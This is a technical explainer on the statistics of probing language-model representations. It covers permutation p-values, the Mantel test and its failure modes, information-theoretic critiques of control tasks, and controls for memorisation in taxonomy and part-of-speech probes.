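Averaging ten permutations gives a fairly steady control score, but ten are too few for a significance test at the usual 5% level. A permutation test assumes, for the sake of argument, that the words' places in the tree have nothing to do with their vectors. The real arrangement is then just one more random arrangement. Among $R$ controls and the real arrangement, it is equally likely to finish in any of the $R+1$ places. If $b$ controls score at least as well as the real arrangement, the p-value is

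$$p = \frac{b+1}{R+1}$$

If the real tree scores better than all ten controls, $p$ is 1/11, or about 0.09. The smallest possible $p$ is 0.01 with 99 controls and 0.001 with 999.

Many researchers leave out the added ones and report $b/R$, which can be zero. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) shows why this is a mistake. Even when there is no real relationship, the true arrangement beats all ten controls once in 11 attempts on average. A researcher who reports this as $p = 0$ and uses a 5% threshold will therefore report a false positive about 9% of the time. The shorter formula still appears, for example in *Statistical and computational methods for integrating microbiome, host genomics, and metabolomics data*.

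The mistake is more serious when there are many tests. With 30,000 genes and 1,000 permutations each, Phipson and Smyth expect about 30 p-values of exactly zero even if no gene has any effect, and no correction for multiple testing can remove them. Probing studies run fewer tests, but they often try every layer. For BERT-large's 24 layers, the Bonferroni correction requires a p-value of at most 0.05/24, or about 0.002, and so at least 479 controls per layer. Alternatively, a researcher can take the best score across layers for the real tree and for each control, then run a single test on those scores.

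According to *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014), the formula is exact only under certain conditions, including that the controls are effectively different from one another and from the real arrangement. If an arrangement can repeat, the p-value is slightly too high, which is a safe error. This hardly matters with thousands of words, but the tree with eight leaves has only 314 wrong arrangements, so it's better to test all of them than to sample at random.

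Retraining a probe for each of 999 controls would take about 83 hours at Limisiewicz and Mareček's training speed, whereas shuffling the words after training requires no new probes.

A small p-value shows that chance alone is unlikely to explain the real score. It doesn't measure the size of the effect, because with thousands of words even a very weak relationship can score higher than all 999 controls.

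### Word pairs and the Mantel test

Ordinary significance tests for a correlation assume independent observations, and pairs of words are far from independent. Orhan and colleagues' 35,352 nouns form about 625 million pairs, and moving a single noun to another place in the tree changes its distances to all 35,351 others. A test that treated these pairs as independent would count a correlation of 0.0001 as significant at the 5% level.

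Nathan Mantel, an American biostatistician, published a test for such data in 1967. He wanted to know whether cases of cancer that were close in space were also close in time. Guillot and Rousset (2011), in *Dismantling the Mantel tests*, describe his procedure, which for words runs as follows:

1. Make a table of the distances between every two words in the tree, and another of their distances according to the vectors.
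2. Multiply the matching entries of the two tables and add up the products.
3. Shuffle the words in one table, so that each word's whole row and column move together, and compute the sum again.
4. Repeat step 3 many times and compare the real sum with the shuffled ones.

A researcher can replace the sum of products with a Spearman correlation. Leaf permutation, described earlier, is the same procedure applied to the leaves of a tree.

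Shuffling the entries of the distance table one by one, instead of permuting the words, can make the p-value far too small. In the eight-leaf example, suppose a probe's distances form a tree that separates plants from animals but gets every sibling pair wrong. Its Spearman correlation with the real tree is 0.90. Of the 315 ways to arrange the words, nine score at least that high, so the p-value is 9/315, or 0.03. Shuffling the 28 distances separately allows about 15 billion different tables, of which only 623 score that high, so the p-value is about 0.00000004. Almost none of those tables could come from a tree, so outscoring them is weak evidence that the probe has recovered the taxonomy.

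In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) took the same precaution with reasoning tasks. They trained a probe on each of 25 tasks and tested it on the other 24, for 600 scores. To check whether probes transfer better between tasks of the same type, they shuffled the types among the 25 tasks rather than among the 600 scores. None of 100,000 shuffles produced as large a difference between same-type and different-type transfer as the real types did, so the p-value is 1/100,001.

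### When the Mantel test fails

Guillot and Rousset found that the Mantel test gives far too many false positives when both variables have a structure of their own. They simulated two unrelated quantities that each varied smoothly over a map, as temperature and the frequency of a gene might. At the greatest smoothness they tried, a test with a nominal false-positive rate of 5% had an actual rate of 25% to 40% with 50 locations, and up to 55% with 200.

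The shuffle causes these false positives. Two quantities that vary smoothly across space often correlate by chance, because each has similar values at neighbouring places. Shuffling one of them breaks up its smoothness, so the shuffled correlations stay closer to zero than chance correlations between two smooth quantities would. A common remedy, the partial Mantel test, first uses regression to remove the effect of geographical distance, but it didn't help much because most of the smoothness remained. With the locations and elevations from a study of a parasitic worm in Cameroon, the partial test still had a false-positive rate of 27.5%.

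Researchers disagree about how serious the problem is. *Future Tense and Economic Decisions*, a study of grammar and saving habits, cites work that found no excess of false positives and work that found the test too likely to miss real relationships. It also cites a simulation in which the test gave false positives when languages borrowed from one another. Guillot and Rousset's explanation accounts for some of this disagreement, because it predicts the problem only under certain conditions.

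Guillot and Rousset consider the test suitable for checking whether a variable depends on position in a fixed layout, provided that the variable's statistical behaviour is the same throughout the layout. The basic test of a taxonomy probe is a check of this kind, because WordNet is a fixed layout and the researcher wants to know whether the vectors depend on position in it. The proviso may not hold exactly, since some branches of WordNet are much denser than others, but a small p-value is still reasonable evidence that the vectors are related to the tree.

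Comparing two sets of results over the same tree would be riskier. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether probes on two language models make related errors. Each probe's errors probably cluster by branch, because related words tend to have similar vectors. Shuffling the words would break up these clusters, so the two sets of errors could appear related even if they weren't. Biologists have the same problem with species, and *The metabolic domestication syndrome of budding yeast* uses a Mantel test whose permutations take the evolutionary tree into account. For words, shuffling only within branches would preserve some of the clustering.

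### The case against control tasks

All of this assumes that the control score is worth subtracting. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that it isn't, at least for control tasks with random answers. In their view, a probe should estimate how much information the vectors contain about the correct answer. If $T$ is the answer and $R$ the vector, the information is

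$$I(T; R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

Here $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the answer before seeing the vector, and $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Any actual probe leaves at least as much uncertainty as a perfect one, so the most accurate probe gives the closest estimate of $H(T \mid R)$. Whether that probe extracts the answer or learns the task doesn't matter, and there is no reason to prefer a simple one.

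Pimentel and colleagues also object to the random answers. In a control task for parts of speech, *love* is always a noun or always a verb, whereas in English it can be either. The best solution to such a task is a lookup table that returns the most common tag for words it hasn't seen. Choosing probes for high selectivity therefore favours those that are bad at memorising, and they see no reason to penalise memorisation, which is part of knowing a language.

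Instead of control tasks, they propose control functions, which keep the true answers and replace the vectors. For example, a control function can replace BERT's vector for a word in a sentence with a fixed vector for that word from fastText, an older method that ignores context. The gain is the information in BERT's vectors minus the information in the replacements. They measured this gain for a multilingual BERT model in 11 languages. For the grammatical relation between two English words, the initial uncertainty was 4.48 bits. BERT's vectors reduced it to 0.45 bits and fastText's to 1.00, so the gain was 0.55 bits, or 12% of the initial uncertainty. This was the largest gain over fastText in any language. For parts of speech, BERT did better than fastText in only five of the 11 languages.

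Some of the measured gains were negative, such as −0.13 bits for parts of speech in Turkish. In theory, the gain can't be negative, because BERT's vectors also identify the word. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the negative values to the difficulty of training a perfect probe on limited data.

Their objection about ambiguity matters less for a taxonomy, where each word has one sense and a fixed place. Their defence of memorisation is stronger, since people have to learn that an owl is a bird and can't work it out. But a researcher wants to know whether the language model or the probe learned it.

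Measuring information can't settle that. If the two words determine the distance, knowing the words leaves no uncertainty about it. Any vectors that identify their words, even random ones, then contain complete information about WordNet. The gain over a control function that keeps the word's identity is therefore exactly zero, both for the best current model and for an untrained one.

Pimentel and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about sentences. Because BERT almost certainly never gives two different sentences the same vectors, its vectors contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. They infer that perfect probes would reveal facts about language and nothing about the model, and suggest that researchers should instead define and measure how easily a probe can extract the information. Testing a linear probe of limited rank on new words is an informal way to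 measure this, and random vectors fail that test although they contain all the information.

How easily a probe can extract information still depends on both the vectors and the probe. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, urges caution in drawing conclusions from the presence of information in a network. A model may represent that owls are birds without using this when it writes about owls.

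### Control scores depend on the model too

Hewitt and Liang assumed that only the probe can learn random answers. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, found a case where the model matters a great deal. They trained a prefix of 200 artificial tokens, placed it before the sentence and the word in question, and let GPT-2 predict the label, instead of training a separate classifier on its vectors. The table gives the percentage of correct part-of-speech tags for this probe and for two ordinary ones. For the untrained network, they reset all of GPT-2's weights at random.

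| Probe | Real tags, trained | Random tags, trained | Selectivity | Real tags, untrained | Random tags, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 19.80 | 13.14 | 7.66 |
| Neural network | 94.01 | 69.58 | 24.43 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Linear | 89.56 | 48.75 | 40.81 | 38.84 | 35.76 |

By selectivity, prompting is the worst of the three probes, because it learns 74.48% of the random tags. The results on the untrained network suggest the opposite, because prompting gets only 13.14% of the real tags right there. Always choosing the most common tag gets 12.58%, so prompting seems to learn almost nothing without a trained model.

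To resolve the contradiction, Li and colleagues trained all three probes on random tags with the untrained network. Prompting fell from 74.48% to 7.66%, and the other two probes also did worse. The control score therefore depends on the network as well as the probe. Li and colleagues suggest that the prefix works like small adjustments inside the network's layers. In a trained network, these could steer the processing towards almost any answer, including arbitrary ones, but in an untrained network, noise would prevent the prefix from learning. They think this explanation needs further study.

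Training doesn't always make memorising easier. Hewitt and Liang also tested an ELMo network with untrained upper layers. Their linear probe learned 75.7% of the random tags from it, compared with 71.2% from the first layer of the trained network and 65.2% from the second. The results may differ partly because this network kept ELMo's trained word vectors, whereas Li and colleagues randomised everything.

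A taxonomy probe's control score doesn't carry over from one model or layer to another. If a probe reaches 0.242 on random trees with BERT's vectors, it might score higher or lower with Llama's, so a researcher has to train the control on the same vectors as the real probe.

### Being able to memorise and actually doing so

A control score shows what a probe can memorise when memorising is the only way to succeed. On the real task, if a model's vectors already follow the taxonomy, training may instead find a simple map from the vectors to the taxonomy and leave the probe's spare capacity unused. This may be true of the prompting probe, since its ability to learn random tags doesn't show that it memorised the real ones.

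Hewitt and Liang sometimes infer what a probe relies on from what it is able to learn. Their linear probe was hardly more accurate on ELMo's second layer than on the network with untrained upper layers (96.6% against 96.3%). Because random tags were harder to learn from the second layer, they concluded that the probe relies more on something the model has learned there. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because they didn't measure how the probe reached its answers on the real task.

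A general rule usually takes fewer examples to learn than a long list, so reducing the training data can help show whether a probe has memorised its answers. Hewitt and Liang cut their 39,832 training sentences to 4,000 and then to 400. For parts of speech, selectivity rose with little loss of accuracy, which suggests that the probe had not needed to memorise much. For links in the parse tree, accuracy fell considerably, which could mean either that the probe had relied on memorisation or that the rule is harder to learn.

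A more direct test would be to put a few wrong answers into the training data. For example, a researcher could move 5% of the words to random places in WordNet and train the probe on the altered tree. If *owl* has been moved to the fish and the probe places it there, the probe has memorised that answer. If the probe still places *owl* among the birds, it is using information in the vectors.

Mehrafarin and Konstas used two controls to separate ability from use. They studied chain-of-thought prompting, in which a language model writes out its reasoning before answering. They took the model's internal vector at each reasoning step and inserted it into a second run, where the model had to answer immediately. A linear probe then predicted from the vector whether the second run would give the correct answer. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average area under the ROC curve was 0.836, where guessing gives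 0.5.

Vectors from early in the reasoning led to correct answers more often than later ones, so the probe could do fairly well just by detecting each vector's position in the reasoning.

- In the origin control, every position in the reasoning gets one random label, which all vectors from that position share. A probe can learn these labels only by recognising the position. It scored 0.615.
- In the within-position control, the real labels are shuffled among vectors from the same position. Each position keeps its true success rate, so a probe can do better than chance only by using those rates. It scored 0.552.

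Subtracting these scores from 0.836 gives selectivities of 0.221 and 0.284. The probe can recognise positions to some extent, but using the positions' actual success rates would have raised its score very little. The gap between the controls varies by task. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the origin control scored 0.554 and the within-position control 0.574.

In a taxonomy probe, word frequency could have the same role as position. Assigning each frequency band an arbitrary place in the tree would show how well the probe can read frequency from the vectors. Shuffling words only with others of similar frequency would show how much of the WordNet score frequency could explain.
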